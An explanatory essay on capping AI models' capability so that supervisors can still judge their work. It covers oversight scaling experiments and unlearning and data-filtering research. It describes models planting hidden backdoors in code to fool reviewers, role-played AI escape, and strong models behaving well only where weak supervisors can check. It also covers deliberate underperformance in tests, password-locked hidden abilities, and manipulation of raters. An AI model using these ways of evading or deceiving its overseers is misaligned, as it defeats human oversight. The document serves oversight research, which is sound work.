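# Capping an AI model's capability so that its supervisor can still judge it

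## What does it mean to cap a model for its supervisor's sake?

A capability cap is a limit that a developer deliberately places on what an AI model can do, what resources it uses, or what it is allowed to do. Developers cap models for various reasons, such as saving money or keeping dangerous knowledge from users. Some AI safety researchers have proposed capping a model so that its supervisor, the person, group or AI system that judges its work, can still tell good work from bad. The capability gap is how much more capable the model is than its supervisor on the matter being judged, and this kind of cap keeps the gap small by limiting the model's capability.

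### Where judgement enters training

Developers build a large language model in two main stages, the first of which is pretraining. The model goes through a very large body of text, assigning probabilities at each point to what might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that what did come next gets a higher probability. The average error that remains is the pretraining loss. No one has to judge the model's predictions at this stage, since the text contains the right answers. Yet in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes the intelligence of modern systems mostly to pretraining and describes the other techniques as ways of harnessing it. So a model can finish pretraining with abilities that nobody chose and no supervisor has examined.

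The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes behavior that scored well more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that models learn through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things.

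Someone or something has to produce that score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the score can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go. People can supply it for driving by demonstrating the task or rating attempts. But a single person can't design a transit system or manage the security of a large computer network, and can't take in enough of the situation to judge an attempt. People might judge such work by its results years later, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late.

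Many real jobs mix these cases. A coding agent, for example, is a model that edits a company's software through tools and submits each change as a patch. A reviewer, who may be an engineer or a smaller model, must approve the patch before it goes in, but is a weaker programmer than the agent. Automatic tests can check part of the work, such as whether the log-in page still loads, but not whether the patch does only what its description claims or whether it opens a security hole that nobody thought to test for. The reviewer's verdict is the only signal on those points, and the developer may use it to reward the agent in training, to approve each patch and to flag problems while the agent is working.

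A reviewer who cannot follow a patch judges it by appearances, such as tidy comments and a confident description. Training on that judgment then rewards those appearances. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a developer uses customers' satisfaction ratings as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises the ratings may keep up a fraudulent appearance or manipulate people into rating it highly.

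Ansh writes on the forum LessWrong that ordinary supervised learning relies heavily on a labeller more capable than the model that learns from the labels, and that this becomes a bigger problem as models get stronger. But the labeller doesn't always have to be more capable. A weak labeller might label only the cases it is confident about, and a model may find the real pattern in the data easier to learn than the labeller's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to measure how large a capability gap a supervisor can tolerate.

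### What a cap is, and what it is not

Most research has tried to deal with the gap by improving the supervisor rather than capping the model. This work is called scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. In the paper's first experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered test questions much better than the assistant alone or people without it. A second line of work, weak-to-strong generalisation, keeps the weak supervisor and tries to make the strong model learn the right lesson from flawed labels. Both approaches combine easily with a cap. For example, a better-equipped reviewer can follow a more capable coding agent, so the cap can be higher.

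Monitoring a model, unlike capping it, does not limit its capability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which a second model reviews an agent's actions and flags any sign that the agent is pursuing a side task. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that detection depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a developer who relies on monitoring has a reason to want a cap as well.

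Refusal training can be mistaken for a cap, but it changes what a model is inclined to do rather than what it has the ability or means to do. For example, a developer can train a coding agent to decline requests for deliberately obscure code. Even if the agent declines nearly every time, it still knows how to write such code. A clever prompt or a little further training may bring the ability back out, which researchers call elicitation.

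A cap can be absolute or relative. An absolute cap is a fixed quantity, such as a ceiling on the computing power used in training, that stays the same whoever the supervisor is. A relative cap moves with the supervisor. The coding agent may be only so much better than its reviewer, and when the reviewer gets better tools, the agent may improve too. An absolute cap is easier to check, but it may not match the point where the supervisor's judgement begins to fail. A relative cap targets that point, but developers need a way to measure both the model and the supervisor. A cap can also combine the two approaches. Under OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, as Kaplan summarises it, developers would stop at set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and go further only once their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a milestone.

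It also matters whether a cap applies to the model itself or to its environment. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats a model's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment. A cap on capabilities is built into every copy of the model, while a cap on the environment doesn't apply to a copy that someone runs elsewhere. Carlsmith divides the environment further by comparing it to a prison, where guards notice and respond to bad behaviour and bars work without responding to anything. In these terms, the coding agent's reviewer is a guard. A rule in the company's software that no patch goes live without two signatures is a bar, and it holds even when the reviewer is careless.

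### Five things a developer can limit

The most direct way to cap a model is to limit its skills. A developer can keep material on some subject out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. A coding agent that has never learned how attackers disguise malicious code would struggle to hide a back door in a patch, but it would also be worse at spotting one.

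Capping computation is less precise. The developer can limit how much is used to train the model, or how much the model may use on each task. If the coding agent can use only a little computation per patch, it can do less of the long reasoning that the reviewer never sees and could not retrace.

The reward horizon is how far into the future an action's consequences can still affect its reward. If the reward for each patch depends only on what the reviewer can see in that patch that day, the agent gains nothing in training from slipping in a harmless-looking change that becomes useful in a different patch months later. If the reward instead depends on the health of the software over a year, training favours year-long plans, and the reviewer has to judge each patch without seeing the plan it belongs to.

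A developer can also limit optimisation pressure, which is how hard training or search pushes the model towards a higher score. For example, the agent might draft many patches and submit the one it expects the reviewer to like best. If it chooses from four drafts, its choice is probably just a good patch, but if it chooses from forty thousand, its choice is more likely to exploit one of the reviewer's blind spots. Pushing a score so far that the quality it was meant to measure falls is called overoptimisation. To limit this pressure, the developer can cap the number of drafts or the amount of training against the reviewer's verdicts.

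The last thing a cap can limit is the model's affordances, meaning the actions open to it in practice. These depend on its tools, network access, memory, permissions and ability to run copies of itself. The coding agent might work on an isolated machine with no internet connection and be unable to deploy its own patch. These limits don't reduce its skill or make the patch easier for the reviewer to read, but they keep a bad patch from doing harm until somebody approves it.

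These limits depend on one another. A ceiling on computation does little if the agent can rent servers with a credit card, and a short reward horizon may do little to restrain an agent that already learned a habit of long-range planning in pretraining.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea predates large language models, and its first proponents worried more about a machine escaping control than about a reviewer's competence. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an oracle AI, a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. This is a nearly pure example of a cap on affordances, and they concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. One of these directly affects supervision, because an oracle's answers are useful only if people act on them, and receiving an answer as text doesn't help people tell whether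 it is good. A coding agent that only recommended patches for engineers to type in by hand would leave its reviewer with the same problem.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classed confining the oracle as a form of capability control, as opposed to selecting the machine's motives. A reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, lists boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires among the methods of capability control. Stunting, which means giving the machine slow hardware, less memory or less information, is the earlier idea closest to capping a model for its supervisor's sake. Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, which John Danaher explains in a summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. A machine stunted too little can overcome its handicaps, but too much stunting makes it just another piece of dumb software. Bostrom also didn't trust restricting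 a system's data to a narrow field such as peptide chemistry, because a sufficiently able system might infer a good deal about the rest of the world from that data.

Bostrom also described an early way to limit an AI's reward horizon. The AI values secret codes, or reward tokens, which its operators hand over one at a time. It gets 99% of its maximum utility from the first token, 99% of what remains from the second, and so on, so all the tokens after the next one together add only 1%. Suppose that misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than 1%. The extra risk from misbehaving lowers the AI's expected utility by about 1% of the maximum. That is roughly all the later tokens could add, and a cooperative AI can expect to get most of them anyway, so the AI does better by cooperating. Bostrom still doubted the scheme, partly because people might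 be unable to tell whether the AI's results were good for them, a problem that steep discounting does not solve.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) set the cap at human ability. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers have deliberately limited it to match a person's performance. They derived figures from estimates of the brain's capacity. They estimated that the brain stores at most about 10¹⁵ bits, but judged anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe for a machine because it could then hold an offline copy of Wikipedia. They also proposed slowing the machine's access to memory and building in human biases. For example, a machine subject to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take, would be bad at planning a takeover.

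The figures are outdated, since many language models now take up far more than 10 gigabytes without matching people at everything. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves acknowledged that the brain may be an inefficient computer, so a machine with fewer operations per second could still outthink it. They also conceded that a system under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent. They ran no experiments. But their idea that the right level for a cap depends on the people who have to live with the machine still holds.

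Christiano and his colleagues approached the same relation from the supervisor's side with a method called iterated amplification. It starts with a person and an untrained model. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the model, and combines their answers. The model then trains to reproduce the team's answers, and the person repeats the process with the improved copies. To judge whether a patch is safe, for example, a reviewer would ask one copy which functions the patch touches, another whether a stranger's input can reach them, and so on. Christiano and his colleagues write that the team is always "modestly smarter" than the model on its own. The model stays below its supervisor, without anyone forcibly holding it back, because it learns only from the supervisor's answers.

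They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a fixed program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. As they point out, these experiments don't show whether people can break up messy real questions. The model also began by answering at random, so it never knew more than its teacher, and amplification needed no extra step to keep it behind. A pretrained model may already know more than its reviewer when this training starts, and then the developer has to limit the model to keep the reviewer ahead.

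### Three tests for a cap

A cap on a coding agent must first make the reviewer better at telling its good patches from its bad ones; weakening the agent is not enough. Carlsmith notes that AI abilities are likely to be uneven, so a system of roughly human level overall might still come up with strategies that people fail to recognise. He also notes that a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at every cognitive task, so a cap that keeps systems close to human ability rules out building one. On his account, caps matter most for less capable systems that might later help with the harder problem of superintelligence.

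A cap must also hold if training rewards the agent for finding a way round it, if users add tools or train the model further, or if a competitor does without one. *Superintelligence 13* observes that a capped AI risks being overtaken by an uncapped one as soon as somebody else is less careful, which makes caps a way to gain time. Checking that a cap is in place can also be hard, because a model might deliberately underperform in tests.

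The third test is how much usefulness the limit takes away. Bostrom's dilemma about stunting applies to every limit on the list, though it may be more severe for some than for others. If the coding agent is so restricted that the reviewer could have written the patch faster alone, the agent is safe, but the company has no reason to run it.

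## How far ahead of its supervisor can a model be before judgement fails?

To set a relative cap, a developer has to know how quickly a supervisor's judgement worsens as the supervised model's lead in capability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by treating oversight as a two-player game. They had language models of different abilities play against one another and fitted curves to the results.

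In each game, one model is the supervisor, which the paper calls Guard, and another, called Houdini, tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles against every other, which gives a table of how often each supervisor beat each opponent. Engels and colleagues turn that table into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win. Each model gets a separate rating for each role, because a model that supervises well isn't necessarily good at getting past a supervisor.

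Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the supervisor's rating is L points above its opponent's, the supervisor's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−L/400)).

With equal ratings, the supervisor wins half the time. It wins ten games in eleven when it is 400 points ahead and one in eleven when it is 400 points behind. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess.

### From general ability to skill at oversight

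These ratings measure skill at one game, but a developer is more likely to cap a model's general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore also measured general ability, using each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. This measure is rough, since people may vote for a pleasant style.

They then propose a simple shape for the relation between the two ratings. Below some level of general ability, a player is hopeless and small improvements make no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Above some higher level there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between these two plateaus the rating climbs in a straight line. If g is general ability, g₁ and g₂ are the two thresholds and E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, then

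rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁) for g between g₁ and g₂,

and the rating stays constant outside that range. The slope α is the number of points a player gains in the game for each extra point of general ability.

Engels and colleagues checked the shape of the curve by having models write programs to play a counting game, in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. Scores were low and flat among the weakest models, rose steadily among the middle ones, and levelled off among the best, which had found the winning strategy and could improve no further. The four oversight games gave less complete curves, so they used a statistical criterion to decide how much of the full shape the data could support.

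| Game | What the supervisor has to do | What happens as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the hidden killer among them by talking and voting | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers and picks the right one | The judge improves, the debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw that another model has put into a program | The model planting flaws improves steeply, the reviewer hardly at all |
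| Wargames | In a role-play, a monitor stops a fictional company's AI from escaping | The monitor improves, the AI hardly at all |

In Debate and Wargames, the fitted lines give no reason to cap the supervised model's capability. A more capable model was about as easy to supervise as a less capable one, and success depended mainly on the supervisor's own ability.

Both results have caveats. In Debate, a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent, so persuasive skill largely cancels out. The set-up also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to fool the judge. On one of the four sets of questions, the judges barely improved with ability. In Wargames, the models all tried similar strategies, and they only described an escape, which is very different from carrying one out.

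Backdoor Code most closely resembles the case of the coding agent and its reviewer. Reviewers started with a large advantage, since even the strongest models planting flaws did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. But extra ability helped the model planting flaws far more than it helped the reviewer, so reviewers will lose their advantage if this trend continues.

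To succeed, a backdoor had to pass the program's hidden tests, produce a wrong answer on an input the model had chosen, and escape the reviewer's notice. The line was steep because stronger models' backdoors more often met the first two conditions. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger model's was no more likely to fool the reviewer than a weaker model's. A cap would therefore have usefully reduced the number of working backdoors, but it would not have made the reviewer any better at recognising one. The line should flatten once models nearly always write backdoors that work. The backdoors tested were simple flaws in short programs, often obvious to people, whereas a real attack might spread across many files.

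### Turning a success rate into a cap

If a company wants its reviewer to win 90% of such games, setting p to 0.9 in the formula gives 10^(−L/400) = 1/9, so L = 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. A 99% success rate requires a lead of about 798 points. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be less than 1 in 10,000 per year. Failing in only one game in 10,000 would require a lead of about 1,600 points.

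Those are points in the game, and the company needs a limit in points of general ability. Let h be the reviewer's lead over an agent of equal general ability, and let s be the slope of the agent's line. An agent that is d points more able than the reviewer cuts the lead to h − s × d. For a 90% success rate this must be at least 382, so the largest tolerable gap is

d = (h − 382) / s.

If the slope is 1, the value Engels and colleagues use in much of their theoretical work, and the reviewer has a 600-point lead at equal ability, the agent can be up to 218 points more able than the reviewer. A slope of 2 halves this limit to 109 points, and a slope of one half doubles it to 436. If the slope is zero, there is no limit.

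The allowance can also be negative. In one of the paper's illustrations, the supervisor leads by only 200 points at equal ability, with a slope of 1. By the formula, the agent would then have to be 182 points less able than its reviewer. A company in that position would do better to change how it reviews patches than to look for the right cap.

The allowance also changes as models improve. In Mafia, the supervisor's line is steeper, so its lead at equal ability grows and a better supervisor can tolerate a larger gap. In Backdoor Code, the lead shrinks. If the company replaces its reviewer and its agent with models that are each 100 points more able, a gap that was safe before may be too wide. A company using a relative cap on a coding agent would therefore need to remeasure the allowance regularly, even if it kept the gap constant.

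### A cap that rises in steps

If the most capable model a supervisor can judge is still too weak to be useful, the developer can try to reach a more capable one in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model supervises the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. In effect, it caps each model's capability relative to its supervisor's, and the cap rises whenever a new supervisor takes over.

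The developer has to choose the number of steps. With more steps, the gap at each one is smaller and the supervisor is more likely to win. But every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculate that product for different numbers of steps and pick the number that makes it largest.

Suppose again that the reviewer has a 600-point lead at equal ability, that both lines have a slope of 1, and that the target is 1,000 points above the reviewer. In a single step, the reviewer is 400 points behind in the game and succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 500 points each raise the success rate to 41%. With six steps, each supervisor wins about 92% of the time, but all six must win, so the overall rate is 62%. Six is the best number of steps, and a seventh lowers the rate slightly.

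A stronger target makes this worse, because reaching it takes bigger steps or more of them. In the same example, a target 2,000 points ahead requires eleven steps and lowers the chance of success to 39%. For a five-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each supervisor has to win about 98% of its games, which takes a lead of about 669 points at each step instead of 382.

Adding steps to a chain doesn't always help. With the 200-point lead from the paper's illustration and a target 500 points ahead, one step succeeds 15% of the time, two steps 18% and three steps 16%. When the supervised model has the advantage even at equal ability, a single step appears to be best, because dividing the gap only adds games that the supervisor will probably lose. When supervisors have an overwhelming advantage and both slopes are 1, the best number of steps approaches one per 174 points of general ability.

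Engels and colleagues applied the method to their four games, with a target 400 points more able than the first supervisor. Even with the best number of steps, they estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a supervisor who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Success generally falls further as the target gets stronger, though in Debate it levels off near 50%. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for some range of targets, but beyond that range extra steps do no better than attempting the whole gap at once.

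These percentages are extrapolations. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a post by the same team, lists models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two of them were 400 points apart. The estimates extend the fitted lines and assume that neither side reaches its upper plateau. This matters most in Backdoor Code, where a 10% success rate is far from anything the reviewers experienced in the actual games. The strongest model listed is a version of GPT-4o, which is now well behind the frontier.

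The experiments also tested only single steps. In a real chain, a model that hid a flaw from its supervisor would go on to judge the next model, so one mistake could make later ones more likely. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence between steps could compound errors or dampen them. They also told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, so the results may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

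The risk of failure also compounds over time if developers run a new chain for every generation of models and a failure is permanent. If each chain has a 10% chance of failing, at least one will more likely than not have failed after seven generations.

### Weak teachers and weak judges

Earlier researchers asked narrower versions of the same question. In the founding result on weak-to-strong generalisation, Burns and colleagues (2023) found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels could outperform the weaker model.

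Later work made the result less reassuring. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yang and colleagues in which the strong model sometimes behaved as its weak teacher expected on matters the teacher could evaluate, but misbehaved on matters it could not. This pattern appeared across the study's experimental settings and became more pronounced as the capability gap widened. It is probably the most direct support for capping the gap, because the model's work could look fine on average while the misbehaviour was concentrated where the teacher could not detect it.

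A wider gap doesn't always have that effect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used an automatic lie detector to pick out suspicious answers for more expensive human review. Undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 14% in models with 405 billion. The detector in that comparison caught 99% of lies, and a supervisor with a detector that good may have little to fear from a larger model. When a model has been trained to please its judges, how well they do also depends on how hard the training pushed it.

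Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak language models judge stronger ones, rather than teach them, across a wide range of tasks, and compared several ways of presenting the evidence. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. In experiments of this kind, both human and model judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate.

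The two formats also respond differently to a stronger model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan and colleagues (2024) found judges agreed with a consultant more often as the consultant got stronger. Since the consultant was wrong half the time, stronger consultants made the judges less accurate. But earlier studies of debate found that a stronger model could improve the judge's accuracy, because it was also better at exposing its opponent's mistakes. So a company might need to cap an agent that defends its own patches. If a second agent of equal ability argued against each patch, the company might not need the cap, which might even make its supervisor's judgements less accurate.

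Engels and colleagues followed Kenton and colleagues' set-up in their Debate game but used many more judges. They found that better judges did better, but better debaters did not. This is encouraging for debate, but it has little bearing on a lone model explaining its own work, which is how most people now encounter models.

### When the supervisor fails for another reason

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) held the task fixed and found that supervisors failed for reasons that had little to do with their ability. The studies above all vary the ability of one model or the other, which can make ability look like the whole explanation.

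Xu's monitors check whether an assistant, in a service that many customers share, has leaked one customer's data to another. A customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, the assistant replies with one, and the monitor reads the exchange. If a leaked address looks like any other address, the exchange reads the same whether the reply is correct or a leak. Because the transcript doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell the two apart, no monitor can do better than chance, however capable it is, and capping the assistant wouldn't help.

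Other leaks are easier to see. Xu measures how easy with total variation distance, which runs from 0, when clean and leaking exchanges look alike, to 1, when they never overlap. The best accuracy that any monitor can reach is

½ + ½ × the total variation distance,

where accuracy is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean replies it approves. At a distance of 1 perfect accuracy is possible. An example is a reply that gives a blood group as the customer's delivery address. A 20-line program that checked replies against lists of valid values caught every such leak.

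Nine language models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, fell far short of the limit on these obvious leaks. They averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu found no sign that the more able models came closer to the limit. The rank correlation was 0.15, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. With only nine models, though, the test could have detected only a large effect.

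Xu then added one instruction to the prompt, telling the monitor to check whether the reply was the right kind of value for the field. Average accuracy on obvious leaks rose from 58.9% to 83.8% across the seven models in this comparison. On leaks no one could detect, accuracy stayed at chance, as it should. The models could already recognise a blood group, but did not check for one without the instruction.

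Another experiment tested the effects of a monitor's information and its procedure separately, this time with leaks that are invisible in a single exchange. Monitors that had only the exchange scored 50.5%, and 50.4% when told to imagine how a second run of the same request might have gone and compare the two. Xu also ran the request again with a different customer's data present. Monitors shown both replies scored 65.8%, or 90.0% if they were also given an explicit rule for comparing them. Six models that received the customer's true stored value averaged 68.2% without a rule, and all six got every case right with the rule.

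Xu does not rule out a role for ability. After the added instruction, the models still fell 16.2 points short of the limit, and greater ability might close some of that gap. Xu also withdrew an earlier claim that the shortfall was independent of capability. The remedy did not transfer reliably. On a test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whoever is asking), monitors with a second run and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. In long sessions, two of the seven models got much worse, while the others held steady or improved.

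Xu's study has a more basic limit as evidence about caps. The leaks came from a random draw, and nothing in the experiment was trying to hide them. Xu varied the supervisor's ability but never gave it a more cunning opponent. METR found that detection depended on the relative strength of agent and monitor, but its agents were pursuing a side task, where the supervised model's ability has more chance to matter. Still, the reviewers in Backdoor Code also gained very little from greater general ability. They too may have lacked a good procedure, although Engels and colleagues did not test that.

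Another problem is that people tend to believe a system with a good record. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4, which got 75% of the questions right. Participants knew that it was correct most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no overall difference, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

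In a second study, people who checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching the internet became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Giving some participants the model's guidance on how to research its claims did not help overall. A supervisor that expects the model to be right, and reads the evidence accordingly, can make this mistake even when it isn't far behind the model. A cap that made the model wrong more often might eventually reduce that trust, but people would get more wrong answers in the meantime.

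Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which people did well with an unreliable assistant. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. People may have done well partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the assistant's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and its advantage shrinks as models improve. The gap between model and supervisor does seem to matter here, but it is a gap in particular knowledge, which a general rating would not show.

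Even a correct warning may not be enough to protect a less able model. Coffey and colleagues had one model try to sell a used car to another. The seller had instructions to conceal a transmission fault that would cost about $6,000 to repair. A small third model read the seller's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and warned the buyer whenever the seller was hiding something. Buyers walked away more often with these warnings, but less able buyers still often accepted bad deals.

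This result conflicts with Xu's less than it first appears to. The weaker models had the information and still failed, but the warning described only the problem, not what the buyer should do about it. A rule such as "after a warning, ask for an inspection or leave" would have removed much of the need for judgement. The experiment does not show whether weak buyers would have followed such a rule.

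### When a task comes with its own checks

For some tasks, a supervisor can still judge a model that is far more capable. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse a person with limited time and attention who questions a model of unlimited ability. They ask when the person can safely accept a claim without understanding how the model reached it.

One example is multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, which is long and error-prone by hand. A person can check a claimed answer quickly with Freivalds' test, multiplying the original matrices and the claimed answer by a random list of zeros and ones and seeing whether the results match. A wrong answer passes one such test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most about 3% of the time. These limits hold however clever the model is, because it has to give its answer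 before the person picks the random lists.

The person can still make mistakes. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also adds a chance that a true claim is rejected because the person slipped or the model explained it badly. If a true claim passes each check 98% of the time, a series of five checks rejects about one true claim in ten. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can still reject enough false claims and accept enough true ones where one large check cannot, provided that dividing the work makes each piece sufficiently easier.

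Their guarantee depends on knowing how often a false claim can survive a check. That rate can be worked out from the structure of matrix multiplication, but usually not for a code review, because nobody knows what share of security holes a given question would expose. Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another about difficult science and general-knowledge problems. Answers that were not revised were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

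So the coding agent may need a different limit for each part of its job. If it claims to have made a calculation faster without changing the results, the company can use a very strong agent, because it can check the claim by running both versions on many random inputs. To find out whether the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching, the reviewer needs a second run under different conditions, and a cap can't replace that run. A cap helps most where the reviewer must follow an unfamiliar design or judge a long argument, and where a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to see.

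The company can test which situation it is in before giving up any capability. It can plant known flaws in patches from a strong agent and a weaker one, keep the reviewer and its instructions the same, and compare how many flaws the reviewer misses. It should count only flaws that work, since a weaker agent will produce fewer of them, which would make its result look better than it is. It can then repeat the test after giving the reviewer a checklist or the output of a second run. If the checklist reduces misses more than switching to the weaker agent does, the company should keep the stronger agent and improve the review.

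## Can the skills that defeat a supervisor be left out of a model?

If the company's reviewer still misses too many flaws even with a checklist and the output of a second run, the company could switch to a weaker coding agent, but that agent would also be worse at programming. A narrower cap would leave out only the skills that help a bad patch get approved, such as disguising malicious code, persuading a doubtful reviewer, knowing how the company checks patches, and telling a test from real work.

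Developers can filter a subject out of the training text, concentrate knowledge of it in one part of the network and later delete that part, or try to erase the knowledge from a finished model. Most experiments have targeted hazardous biology, or harmless stand-ins such as medicine or a foreign language, because developers mainly wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from users.

### Hiding an ability and never learning it

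A model can do badly at a task it is able to do well. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) demonstrated this by training models to give a weak model's answer to a problem unless a password appeared before and after the problem, in which case they gave a strong model's answer. The models looked weak to anyone without the password, but further training on a few good answers often restored the strong performance.

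A model can be trained to behave almost exactly as if it lacked a skill and still retain it, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When both models were later trained on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random values and was trained only to copy the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. They found the same pattern when the skills to be removed were multiplication and division.

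The comparison with a model that never learned Korean is important because a test can itself put new information into a model, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out. A model that does well after retraining may simply have learned the subject from the test. Lee and colleagues gave all three models the same Korean text, so the difference in speed must come from something the bilingual model had kept.

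This matters to a supervisor even without an attacker, because a company usually keeps training its coding agent, and that training might accidentally restore a hidden skill.

### Unlearning, and copying the result into a fresh network

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two collections of text, one covering what the model should lose and one covering what it should keep. One method trains the model to predict the first collection badly and the second well. Another trains it to spread its guesses evenly over every possible next word on the forbidden subject. A third, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on forbidden text towards a random direction and keeps its activations on other text close to what they were.

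These methods need few labelled examples and little computation, but further training quickly reverses their effect. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then trained the model on biology again. It regained its earlier performance on biology within 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). A model that had never seen the articles on biology and neighbouring subjects took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, to reach that level. The biology articles in the training set contained about 137 million tokens, so the second model had to learn much of the subject from scratch.

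Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning harder to reverse. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new network with random starting values to match the unlearned model's predictions on a large body of unlabelled text, a process called distillation. The new network picks up the abilities that show in those predictions, but little of the suppressed ability, because the predictions don't show it. In some of their tests, the new network relearned the forbidden subject almost as slowly as a model trained on data with that subject filtered out.

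Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. The damaged network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are

(1 − α) × the unlearned model's weights + α × β × random noise.

At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the network is entirely random. A larger α makes the forbidden ability harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. The choice of β mattered less. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Producing it took 60–80% as much computation as training from scratch and required labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

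The language and arithmetic models were very small, and the method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a real model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little text, 0.015% of the amount used in its original pretraining. A developer with the full training data could check this.

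*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a different way to slow relearning. Training changes a network by sending a correction signal back through it, and each internal gate scales that signal by the slope of the gate's response curve. The method pushes selected gates to where the curve is almost flat, so very little of the signal gets through. A model might still relearn the skill through gates that weren't selected.

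### Filtering the training text

One way to keep a model from learning something is to remove it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages. The first passes any document that contains fewer than two words from a blocklist, which includes words such as "pathogen". This clears about 92% of the collection. A small language model then filters the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skips the second stage and discards every document with two or more blocklisted words.

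The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer to a biothreat question separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge back in, and the models still substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, added after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps.

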